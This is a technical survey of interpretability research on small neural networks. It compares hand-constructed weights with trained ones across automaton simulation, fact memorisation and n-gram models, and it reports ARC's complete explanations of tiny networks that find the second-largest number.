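Only correspondence is an interpretability finding, because the other two would hold even if nobody had ever trained a network. For example, hand-written weights show that two units are enough to find the second-largest of two numbers, regardless of what weights training produces. Existence results still help interpretability researchers by showing how small a network could be, and therefore how much of a trained network's size needs another explanation.

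### One unit for each state and symbol

A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed list of states. A table gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. The parity automaton, for instance, has two states, which record whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

It would be natural to give a recurrent network one unit per state, but this fails even for parity. Let $h$ be 1 if the current state is odd and 0 if it is even, and let $x$ be the next symbol. A threshold unit turns on when $uh+vx+b>0$. To signal "odd" correctly at the next step, it has to satisfy four conditions:

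$$v+b>0,\qquad u+b>0,\qquad b\le 0,\qquad u+v+b\le 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $u+v+2b>0$, and adding the last two gives $u+v+2b\le 0$, so no weights work. Another unit for the even state doesn't help, because its value is always $1-h$.

The classical construction, which goes back to Minsky, avoids the problem by using one unit for each pair of state and symbol. The unit $(q,a)$ is on if the automaton was in state $q$ and has just read $a$. It has a connection of weight 1 from every unit whose transition leads to $q$ and another from the input $a$. It turns on if the total exceeds 1.5, which happens only when the automaton has arrived in $q$ and the new symbol is $a$.

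For parity this takes four units. In the order (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1), the recurrent matrix is

$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top two rows pick out the transitions that lead to the even state, and the bottom two pick out those that lead to the odd state. If the network starts with (even, 0) on and reads 1, 1, 0, it runs as follows:

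| Input | Recurrent signal to the "even" units | Recurrent signal to the "odd" units | Unit that turns on | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (even, 1) | Odd |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (odd, 1) | Even |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (even, 0) | Even |

The output layer reports "odd" when (even, 1) or (odd, 0) is on.

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues build the same thing from tanh units. They make the weights large enough to push every unit close to −1 or 1, so tanh acts like a threshold. They find the recurrent weights by solving a system of linear inequalities, one for each weight.

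### What the construction costs at scale

The width is the number of states times the number of symbols. An automaton with 1,000 states that reads bytes, which have 256 possible values, needs 256,000 units and about $6.6\times10^{10}$ recurrent weights.

In the threshold version, nearly all of these weights are zero. Each unit sends a signal only to the 256 units in its target state, so about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Units that share a state have identical rows, so the rank of the matrix is at most 1,000. A table of 256,000 entries determines the whole network. The explanation stays manageable at sizes where the network is far too large to be practical, whereas interpretability researchers usually study networks that are practical to run but hard to explain.

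### When fewer units are enough

Much smaller constructions exist. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) cites a 1995 result by Indyk that any automaton with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols fits into a network whose width is proportional to $|\Sigma|\sqrt{|Q|}$. With a constant factor of 1, the example above would need about 8,100 units and 66 million recurrent weights.

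Some automata need that many units. An arbitrary transition table has $|Q|\times|\Sigma|$ unrelated entries, all of which the network must store in its weights. A network of width $d$ has $d^2$ recurrent weights, so if each weight holds a limited number of bits, the width must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of states.

The saving can be far greater when the table has a pattern. For example, an automaton that only has to store the last two bytes has $256^2=65{,}536$ states, and the classical construction would use almost 17 million units. But a byte has eight bits, so 16 units can store both bytes. At every step, the first eight units copy their contents to the other eight, and the new byte overwrites the first eight, so the recurrent matrix needs only eight non-zero weights. Karuvally and colleagues' theory of episodic memory uses the same arrangement of shifting blocks.

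Recurrent networks can also handle nested brackets with far fewer units than an automaton needs states. With ten kinds of bracket nested up to five deep, an automaton needs on the order of 100,000 states, because each state has to record which brackets are open and in what order. A recurrent network needs a number of units proportional to $5\log_2 10$, which is about 17. Since human language also nests phrases inside phrases, this result had suggested that recurrent networks are particularly suited to hierarchical structure.

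Svete and colleagues show that a language doesn't have to be hierarchical for a recurrent network to represent it compactly. They consider machines with a stack, a list that holds at most $m$ symbols. Adding a symbol to the top moves the others down one place, and the bottom one drops out if the stack is full. A recurrent network can represent such a machine compactly if the stack changes in a sufficiently simple way. Without this restriction, the machines can imitate any finite automaton, and the saving in network size disappears.

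As with factoring, the width of the network adds up over the places in the stack, while the number of states multiplies.

However, a network that needs few weights to keep track of the context may still need many to predict the next byte. If a linear output layer reads 16 units, it computes the score for each possible next byte from 16 weights and a constant. Those 17 numbers can't produce an arbitrary score for each of 65,536 contexts, so a compact construction predicts well only if the predictions also have a pattern.

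Svete and colleagues suggest that languages with compact representations may also be easier for recurrent networks to learn. This is plausible, but showing that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so the suggestion needs evidence from trained networks.

### Comparing constructed networks with trained ones

Some of that evidence comes from Muškardin and colleagues, who trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 automata, 54 of them randomly generated. The automata had at most 12 states and 72 transitions, and the training set for each contained 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols. Each layer had as many units as the automaton had transitions, or one and a half times as many, so every network had enough units for the classical construction. Of the 1,416 networks, 1,350 reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

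Hidden states in a constructed network form one tight cluster for each transition. Muškardin and colleagues tested whether trained networks also form clusters, and whether every cluster belongs to a single state of the automaton. The simplest of their clustering methods, k-means, groups points around a chosen number of centers and uses no information about the automaton.

They also built a network by formula for each automaton that accepts or rejects strings, added random noise to its weights, and then trained it. This gave 95 networks with perfect accuracy.

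| Method | Success in 1,350 networks trained from scratch | Success in 95 perturbed and retrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on the true states | 91% | 97% |
| k-means, 2 clusters per state | 15% | 40% |
| k-means, 4 clusters per state | 32% | 75% |
| k-means, 6 clusters per state | 47% | 95% |
| k-means, 8 clusters per state | 58% | 95% |

Clustering succeeded if no cluster mixed hidden states from different automaton states. With only one cluster per automaton state, k-means succeeded in 49 of the 1,350 networks. Most trained networks therefore spread each automaton state over several clusters, as the classical construction does. When clustering succeeded, Muškardin and colleagues extracted an automaton from the clusters, and removing its redundant states recovered the original.

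This is weaker evidence for correspondence than it may seem. Any network that always answers correctly has to distinguish the automaton's states, whatever its mechanism, because any two states require different answers on some later input. A linear classifier can also separate the states, which correct answers alone don't guarantee, but this doesn't show that the network has one unit per transition.

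Mean shift, another clustering method, doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. At a setting that worked for nearly all networks in both groups, it found an average of 25 clusters in the retrained networks and 136 in those trained from scratch. The randomly generated automata in the retrained group had 30 transitions on average, so these networks seem to have kept roughly one cluster per transition. Training from scratch apparently produces less orderly clusters. The groups aren't fully comparable, though, because the networks trained from scratch included inaccurate ones and a second type of automaton.

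Clusters matched the automaton least well in plain networks with ReLU units. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this is because tanh units can settle at their limits, as in the construction, whereas a ReLU has no upper limit. They compared hidden states, not weights, and avoided very large networks because these would have made clustering harder. Their results therefore can't show whether trained networks move closer to the construction or further from it as they get wider.

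### A challenge to match training by hand

The clearest comparison across sizes comes from a public challenge that two interpretability researchers set in 2026, though it concerns a one-layer feedforward network rather than a recurrent one. The network takes two tokens as input and has to output the label assigned to that pair. The labels are random, so the network can only memorise each one as a separate fact. The challenge is to write an algorithm that turns a list of these facts into weights, without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, and to store as many facts as a trained network of the same size.

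The network first adds up two vectors, one for each token, and applies ReLU:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(E_1[a]+E_2[b]),\qquad \text{logits}=Uz.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the tokens, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are tables of input weights, and $U$ holds the output weights. The network has stored a fact if the correct label gets the highest score. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) uses essentially the same criterion for facts stored in the feedforward layers of transformers.

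The researchers arrived at this design by training many variants of a one-layer transformer and removing the parts that mattered least. The feedforward layer mattered most, and adding it let networks learn 60 to 373 per cent more facts. Simple addition could replace attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, without any loss.

These trials also show that gradient descent can fail to find good weights even when they exist. A network with learned attention can do everything that one with fixed, uniform attention can, yet it usually learned fewer facts. One variant with normalisation steps performed unusually badly. Trained normally, it could store at most 504 facts, but when a reader of the challenge copied in weights from a network without normalisation, it stored 672 perfectly.

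### Storing facts as patterns of inactive units

The researchers' own solution gives each label its own set of hidden units, with overlaps between the sets. For any fact with a given label, all of that label's units have to be inactive. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each unit, list the facts whose label uses that unit.
2. Find the most frequent first tokens in the list and give them an input weight of −1. Do the same for second tokens.
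3. If neither token of a listed fact has received −1, give both a weight of 0.
4. Give all other tokens a weight of +1.
5. Connect each unit to the labels that use it with the same negative output weight, and set all other output weights to zero.

Every listed fact now gives the unit an input of zero or less, because a −1 cancels any +1 and two zeros add to zero. ReLU turns this into zero, so the correct label's score is zero. A wrong label gets a negative score if at least one of its units is active. The network makes a mistake only when all of a wrong label's units are inactive too.

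Marking each label with inactive units makes the comparison exact, because inactive units all have the value zero. Active units have different values, so if they were used instead, a wrong label with a few strongly active units could score higher than the right one.

One unit per label would not be enough, for the same reason that one unit per state fails for parity. Suppose the pairs $(a,c)$ and $(b,d)$ have the label and the pairs $(a,d)$ and $(b,c)$ do not. The unit's inputs for the first two pairs have the same sum as its inputs for the other two. If the unit is inactive for both pairs that have the label, that sum is at most zero, so the unit must also be inactive for at least one of the others. Ruling out that pair takes a second unit.

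### What the exponents measure

The researchers increased the vocabulary, the number of labels and the hidden layer together with the model's dimension $D$, and searched for the largest number of facts $N$ that each network could store. They fitted the law $N=aD^b$, with prefactor $a$ and exponent $b$. The number of weights grows as $D^2$, so a network that stores a constant number of bits per weight should have an exponent of about 2. (It should be slightly lower in practice, because naming one of many labels takes more bits than naming one of a few.)

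| Weights | Exponent, 90% of facts correct | Exponent, all facts correct | Facts stored, compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 1.97 | 2.04 | – |
| Input weights by hand, output weights trained | 2.04 | 2.09 | About 3.5 times fewer |
| All by hand | 1.93 | Lower than for training | About 9.7 times fewer at 90%; about 27 times fewer at one size at 100%, and the gap widens |

At 90 per cent accuracy, the exponents of 1.93 and 1.97 are practically the same. If they were exact, making the model ten times larger would widen the gap between the hand-coded and trained networks by only about 10 per cent. The researchers warn against reading much into such small differences. The hand-coded network falls short in its prefactor, since it needs about three times the dimension, and so almost ten times the weights, to store as many facts as a trained one.

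A matching exponent is partial evidence of understanding because it rules out some explanations. The classical automaton construction stores one transition per unit, so its exponent is 1. If trained networks worked that way, a network ten times wider would store ten times as many transitions, rather than a hundred times as many. The hand-coded solution avoids this inefficiency, and what it leaves unexplained does not grow with network size.

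But many different methods can have an exponent of 2, because a method only has to use some fixed fraction of the available capacity. Networks with random input weights and trained output weights had an exponent noticeably above 2, although nobody had designed their input weights. Methods differ mainly in the prefactor, where the hand-coded network stores only about a tenth as much as a trained one.

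The widening gap at 100 per cent accuracy is more serious, and the researchers think it points to a flaw in their algorithm. Training only the output weights removes most of the gap, so the flaw seems to lie mostly in those weights.

This gap would matter even more in a recurrent network. An automaton's transition table is also a list of facts, each linking a pair (a state and a symbol) to a next state, so a recurrent network could in principle use a similar construction. But it would have to look up a new fact at every step, starting from the result of the previous lookup. If each lookup succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the network never recovered from an error, it would process only about 35 per cent of ten-symbol strings correctly.

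### Likeness to trained weights

The researchers point out that even a hand-coded network that stored as many facts as a trained one might store them differently, and they compared the two kinds of weights. The hand-coded input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. When a trained network had to store only as many facts as the hand-coded one could, its input weights also fell into three groups, though with more spread within each. When the trained network stored as many facts as it could, the groups largely merged.

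Karuvally and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, where the formula fitted a network with spare dimensions but failed for one without. In both cases, the construction was more like the trained network when the network had spare capacity. If training uses nearly all of a large model's capacity, constructions tested on networks with spare capacity may be a poor guide to large models.

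The hidden units differed more fundamentally. The hand-coded network identifies labels by which units are inactive, while the trained networks seemed to use patterns of active units. So capacity grows similarly in both kinds of network, but they probably use different mechanisms.

An extreme case shows how far capacity and likeness can come apart. If the hidden layer has one more unit than there are tokens, a formula can store every possible pair. The first token switches off all units except its own. The second token then writes the number of the correct label into that unit, counting labels from 1. If the unit's value is $v$ and the extra unit always has the value 1, the output layer can give label $c$ the score

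$$2cv-c^2=v^2-(v-c)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=v$. For $v=4$, labels 3, 4 and 5 get scores of 15, 16 and 15. This establishes existence and cheap computation, but only two units are active for any fact, and the researchers doubt that training would ever find such a solution.

They have the same doubt about a more promising construction. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build feedforward layers that provably store a given set of facts. Part of each layer is random, and the rest is found by solving a system of linear equations that requires every fact to be correct. In preliminary tests on the challenge, an adapted version stored more facts than the hand-coded network and the half-trained one, but far fewer than a fully trained one.

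The remaining gap may be closing. In the discussion of the challenge, one of the two researchers reported that AI agents had found constructions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, or slightly better. He had not finished verifying them. He had already set the agents the harder goal of finding constructions whose weights and activity also resemble those of trained networks.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network that memorises a random table of bits. The trained network stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best construction stored 1.58, almost 80 per cent as much. How the trained network stored the additional information remained unexplained.

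### Recurrent weights from n-gram counts

Unlike random facts, text has patterns, and the simplest way to describe them is to count short word sequences. An n-gram model uses these counts to predict the next word from the $n-1$ words before it. A formula that turned such counts into recurrent weights would link a network directly to its training data.

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *State space models can express n-gram languages*, prove that suitable weights exist for a state-space model. Its hidden state follows a linear rule, and ReLU applies only at the output:

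$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=C\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t+b).$$

A word with input vector $x$ contributes $A^kBx$ to the hidden state $k$ steps later. Nandakumar and colleagues choose $A$ so that $A^n = 0$, which removes each word from the hidden state after $n$ steps. For almost any such $A$ and almost any $B$, different contexts then produce different hidden states. With $K$ contexts and $K$ hidden units, they can choose the constants $b$ so that the $K$ vectors after ReLU are linearly independent. Solving a system of linear equations then gives output weights $C$ that produce any desired prediction for each context.

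In the example language, the words "and was too" can be followed by "upset", "angry", "elated" or "excited", each with probability one quarter. The construction gives these four words equal scores and all others a much lower score. It can therefore make arbitrary predictions, unlike the compact constructions for automata, but it needs one unit for every context.

A million contexts would require a million units, a recurrent matrix with $10^{12}$ entries and, by standard methods, about $10^{18}$ operations to solve the equations. The 32,000-token vocabulary of Wang's single-layer language model allows about a billion two-token contexts, although most would never occur in real text.

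The construction also explains little about recurrent weights, since it works with almost any suitable $A$ and $B$. The output weights contain all the information about which words follow which.

Nandakumar and colleagues trained a state-space model on 40 sentences from a language with 145 contexts, and gave it 145 hidden units to match. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all five runs. The eigenvalues of $A$ are all zero in the constructed solution, but after training they were spread out within the unit circle, with one exception outside it. Old words therefore mostly faded gradually, whereas the construction removes them completely. In a plain recurrent network, several eigenvalues were larger than 1, but repeatedly applying the matrix and ReLU still shrank the hidden state.

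Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, start from the trained weights and look for n-grams in them. When the hidden state is small, a linear rule approximates the update:

$$h_t\approx g(x_t)+A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}.$$

The vector $g(x_t)$ is the state the network would reach from zero after reading the word $x_t$, and the matrix $A(x_t)$ describes how that word changes what came before. For the phrase "not good", this gives

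$$h_2\approx g(\text{good})+A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not}).$$

The first term belongs to "good" alone and the second to the pair. For a longer text, the hidden state is a sum of terms, one for each sequence of words ending at the current position. Sun and Lu found that these terms could account for negation and intensifying words in networks trained on sentiment. They also used the terms alone in place of the recurrent network, including in language modelling, where the terms generally did better than older ways of combining word vectors.

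This method stays close to the trained network but doesn't explain where the weights come from. It is approximate in ordinary networks, whereas a similar expansion is exact in Foerster and colleagues' switched linear network. The number of possible terms grows exponentially with the length of the word sequence, so a full description would soon be larger than the network.

Karuvally and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between trained recurrent weights and weights constructed by their formula, using networks of 64 and 128 units. The closest equivalent on real text is Aitken and colleagues' work with 256-unit networks, where word counts predicted the geometry of the hidden states but not the weights. There seems to be no published formula that turns the statistics of a large text corpus into the recurrent weights that training would find.

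## Complete explanations of networks from 10 to 432 parameters

ARC derived its hand-written network for the second-largest of two numbers by analysing a trained one. The analysis is part of AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026 for researchers who hope to understand a network completely. Most of the studies described so far test whether a description fits a network's hidden states or weights, but a complete explanation also has to predict how often the network gives a wrong answer.

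### Two ways to grade an explanation

ARC deduces mechanistic estimates from a network's weights, and these estimates can be good or very poor. The 432-parameter network chooses among ten positions, so before any analysis one could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent, but its true accuracy is 95.3 per cent.

One way to grade an estimate is to compare it with random sampling. Suppose we run a network of accuracy $p$ on $N$ random inputs and use the share of correct answers as our estimate. The expected squared error is

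$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

For the 432-parameter network, sampling has a typical error of about 21 percentage points with one sample, 2.1 points with 100 and 0.21 points with 10,000. The guess of 10 per cent is off by 85 points, so even a single sample does better on average. Each run of the network takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 samples take about 29 million. A mechanistic method that uses that many multiplications has to come within about 0.2 points to match sampling.

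ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that mechanistic methods can always do this, for any architecture and any amount of compute, if given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice may be about as long as the list of weights. Because an algorithm reads the advice, people may be unable to understand it, so a network could pass this test without anyone understanding the network in the ordinary sense.

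The method must not generalise from examples. For example, a rough argument might suggest that a network that reads $n$ bits has an average output of 0. If we then try 100 inputs and get an output of 1 every time, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would put it at $100/2^n$, because it has no reason yet to expect the same output from the untested inputs.

The practical motive is to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Measuring this by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

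ARC's other standard, surprise accounting, measures the surprise of coincidences in bits. A fact that had a 1 in $2^k$ chance of being true carries $k$ bits of surprise. If we expected a network to guess and it answered 1,000 two-way questions correctly, its answers would carry 1,000 bits. A good explanation lowers this number, but it adds some surprise of its own whenever a check of the weights happens to give the result it needs. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation.

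ARC calls a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the storage size of the weights. At 32 bits per weight, the limit is 320 bits for the 10-parameter network and 13,824 bits for the 432-parameter one. ARC generally considers full understanding harder than matching sampling.

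### Six regions in the two-unit network

The trained two-unit network makes about one error in 13,000. To explain this, ARC first rescales the units so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The recurrent matrix then has the form

$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\ r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<p,s\le 1,\qquad q,r\ge 1.$$

Let $u$ and $v$ be the final values of the two units. From the signs of the output weights, the second position's score minus the first's is

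$$\Delta=\beta v-\alpha u,\qquad \alpha,\beta>0.$$

The network points to the second number when $\Delta$ is positive. This is correct when the second number, $x_1$, is smaller than the first, $x_0$.

Suppose $x_0$ is positive. After the first step the hidden state is $(x_0,0)$. At the second step the units receive $x_1-px_0$ and $rx_0-x_1$, and ReLU switches off any unit whose total is negative. This gives three cases:

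| Second number | Units on | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $px_0$ | Second | $\beta(rx_0-x_1)$ |
| Between $px_0$ and $rx_0$ | Both | $(\alpha p+\beta r)x_0-(\alpha+\beta)x_1$ |
| Above $rx_0$ | First | $\alpha(px_0-x_1)$ |

In the top row, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_0$ and $\Delta$ is positive, so the answer is correct. The answer is also correct in the bottom row, where $x_1$ is larger and $\Delta$ is negative. Both cases follow from the inequalities for $p$ and $r$ alone.

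The middle row covers the close comparisons. Here $\Delta$ changes sign exactly at $x_0=x_1$ only if

$$\alpha p+\beta r=\alpha+\beta.$$

A negative $x_0$ gives three more regions, with $q$ in place of $p$ and $s$ in place of $r$. In both middle regions, the trained network satisfies the condition to within about 1 part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from geometry. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane of $x_0$ and $x_1$ is equally likely. The network errs when the inputs fall between its own boundary and the line $x_0=x_1$. Near 45 degrees, an error of 1/2,048 in the slope turns the boundary by half that many radians. There is one such gap for positive $x_0$ and one for negative $x_0$, so together they take up

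$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2{,}048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the full circle. This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

The surprise account for this explanation is as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
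| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, because the calculation is practically exact. The third check looks redundant, because in every outer region the ratio of the two coefficients equals the size of one recurrent weight, which the second check has already compared with 1. Leaving out the third check would reduce the total to 36 bits.

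More than half of the bits come from the numerical balance in the middle regions. Saying only that the network compares its two inputs would not explain this balance, and so would not explain the low error rate. ARC thinks training probably had to produce the balance, which makes 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation. On this basis, ARC considers the network fully understood.

In the hand-written network, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are all 1, which satisfies both balance conditions exactly for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

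### Why checking every region soon becomes impossible

The sign of the first number divides the two-unit network's inputs into two regions. The second number divides each region into three, because as it increases it can cross two thresholds, one for each unit.

With $d$ units, a new number can cross up to $d$ thresholds, so each step after the first can multiply the number of regions by $d+1$ or more. A factor of $d+1$ gives $2\times5\times5=50$ regions for four units and three numbers, and $2\times17^9$, or about 240 billion, for 16 units and ten numbers.

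Many of these thresholds may never be crossed. But even if each step only tripled the number of regions, as in the two-unit network, ten numbers would give 39,366 regions. At one bit per region, checking them would take almost three times the 13,824 bits in the weights, so the explanation would contain more surprise than training could have put into the network. It would also fail the comparison with sampling, which can give a good estimate long before anyone has checked every region.

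Recurrent networks are especially prone to this problem because their size barely grows with sequence length. In this task, each extra number in the sequence adds only one row to the output matrix but can multiply the number of regions.

### Symmetries in the four-unit network

The four-unit network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, ARC considered a full check of the network's regions too long to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid repeating similar checks.

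The hand-written two-unit network has an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, the two units swap values at every step and the two scores swap as well. Three of its six regions are therefore mirror images of the other three and need no separate analysis. Training rarely makes matching weights exactly equal, so the mirror images in a trained network differ slightly, and treating them as identical saves work but loses some accuracy.

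ARC's notes contain two estimates for the four-unit network, which use different symmetries and different amounts of compute. Both estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less certain than it is about the two-unit network.

The researchers again used what they had learned to write better weights by hand. Their four-unit network is right 99.99 per cent of the time and makes about one error for every 150 the trained network makes. The improvement suggests they had identified a method that works, but it doesn't explain the trained network's errors, which the hand-written network mostly avoids.

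### Running maxima in the sixteen-unit network

For the 16-unit network, ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for units with recognisable roles. Units 2 and 4 (counting from 0) receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. After rescaling, and with their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow the rule

$$h_2'=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4),\qquad h_4'=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4),$$

where $x$ is the new number and a prime marks the updated value.

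Both units start at zero, so after the first number unit 2 holds 0 and unit 4 holds the number itself, or 0 if it is negative. From then on, their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. If this running maximum is $m$ and the next number is $x$, the rule moves $m$ into unit 2 and puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m)$ into unit 4. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m)=\max(x,m)-m$, the new sum is the new running maximum, $\max(x,m)$. Unit 2 therefore holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

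Three more units build on this pair:

$$h_7'=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4-x),\qquad h_6'=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-x),$$
$$h_1'=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4+h_6-h_7-x).$$

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. Unit 6 does the same with a maximum that is one step out of date, so it omits the number just before the latest. In unit 1, the difference $h_6-h_7$ replaces the full maximum with one that omits a number. Another number has arrived by then, so the omitted number is two places before the latest.

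For the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4, the units take these values:

| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the latest number, 4, to the last three entries of the bottom row gives the maxima. The maximum is 5 for all four numbers, 5 without the 3, and 4 without the 5. A leave-one-out maximum differs from the full maximum only when the omitted number was the largest, and it then equals the second-largest number.

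ARC extended this pattern by hand to a network with 22 units, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. Some of its errors may occur because these formulas cannot give a value below 0. In about 1.1 per cent of random sequences, the second-largest number is negative, and a leave-one-out maximum can then be 0 instead.

The ten maxima give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but generally not the position of the second-largest. A network needs additional information to do the task.

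### What the 22-unit network leaves unexplained

The hand-built network is more accurate than the trained one, but as with the hand-coded networks in the memorisation challenge, good performance isn't evidence of the same mechanism, so it doesn't make the hand-built network an explanation of the trained one. The hand-built network has 726 weights and 22 units, while the trained one has 432 weights and 16 units, so their units can't correspond one-to-one. The researchers matched only a few of the trained network's units to units in the network they built.

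The hand-built network's accuracy is also a poor estimate of the trained network's. Using 99 per cent as the estimate gives an error of 3.7 points. By the sampling formula above, testing the trained network on just 33 random inputs would give an equally accurate estimate on average.

Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections, so no small group of them can be studied in isolation. The five units with known roles also fit their formulas only approximately, and small errors can build up from one step to the next. ARC didn't work out how these errors affect accuracy, but found that they mattered more for units with more complicated roles.

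| | 2 units | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the sequence | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Weights | 10 | 32 | 432 |
| Accuracy after training | About 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy of hand-built network | 100% | 99.99% | 99%, with 22 units |
| Estimate compared with sampling | Much more efficient | About equal | No adequate estimate |
| Full understanding | Yes | More or less | No |

ARC expects that a solution for the 16-unit network would have to combine descriptions of what individual units do with the symmetry-based checks that worked on the smaller networks. It also expects that an algorithm would need to produce most of the solution. The researchers publicly challenged others to estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling gives for the same compute. Because one estimate could be right by luck, the method also has to work on average over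 noisy copies of the network.

### Readers' attempts on the 432-parameter network

A reader commenting on ARC's announcement examined units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The recurrent input to each was close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with the second-largest counted as zero if it was negative. The weights depended on how long ago the largest number had arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance, though nearer 95 per cent on some subsets of the data.

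This description is more general than ARC's formulas for units 1, 6 and 7, but it comes from fitting the activity. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce that activity, and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent. In these simplified sequences, the hidden state moved along a spiral over time, and the output matrix turned the angle on the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguished sequences in which the largest number came first from those in which the second-largest did. Disabling almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply.

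The reader then looked at which units were on at each step. Once this pattern is known, ReLU only multiplies each unit by 1 or 0, and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. There are 90 of these matrices, one for each pair of positions the two numbers can occupy. When the matrices were combined with the output weights, three singular components explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores if the largest number came first, and one component explained 87 to 93 per cent if it came second. The last stage of the computation therefore seems to use only a few inner products, even though nearly all the units take part.

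A commenter also asked whether the argument could yield a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing these relationships from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with a description of the 90 matrices but gave no such estimate. The network is always right on the simplified sequences, so an account that covers only these cases would predict 100 per cent accuracy, which is 4.7 points too high. Testing the network on about 20 random samples would give an estimate with a similar error. The network's mistakes must come from interference from the other eight numbers, which the simplification removes.

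### Progress on feedforward networks

ARC has made more progress on wide feedforward networks with random weights. Its method tracks the mean and variance of the units' activity from layer to layer, along with more complicated statistics of how units vary together. In tests, the method was competitive with sampling, and the researchers had a sketch of a proof.

They expect random recurrent networks to be much harder, because every step uses the same weights. In a linear network with one unit per layer, two layers with independent random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ of mean zero multiply the input by $w_1w_2$, which also averages zero. If both steps use the same weight $w$, the product is $w^2$, which is never negative. Reusing weights can therefore create systematic effects that random feedforward networks lack. Also, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so even random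 ones may contain complicated structure.

The 432-parameter network differs from the solved case in being recurrent, narrow and trained. ARC has since published more general methods for problems involving random products, and has launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random feedforward networks. These are steps towards an automatic method, but they don't deal with the structure that training creates in a recurrent network.

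### Extracting programs automatically

Another way to avoid explaining each network by hand is to have software write out the algorithm as a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced such a method, called MIPS, for small recurrent networks. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. Change the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights simpler.
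3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas that give the next label and the output.

In the network that adds two binary numbers, for example, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS turned the network into a short program that computes both bits at each position, as a standard adding circuit does.

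Whole numbers can appear in the hidden state as evenly spaced points, with some points missing. For example, if the points lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, and the points represent 1, 2, 4 and 5 with a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2. Michaud and colleagues found that when a network stored several whole numbers, each one usually had its own direction, but the directions were generally not at right angles. This result agrees with the additive part of the factor-structure claim but not with the orthogonal part.

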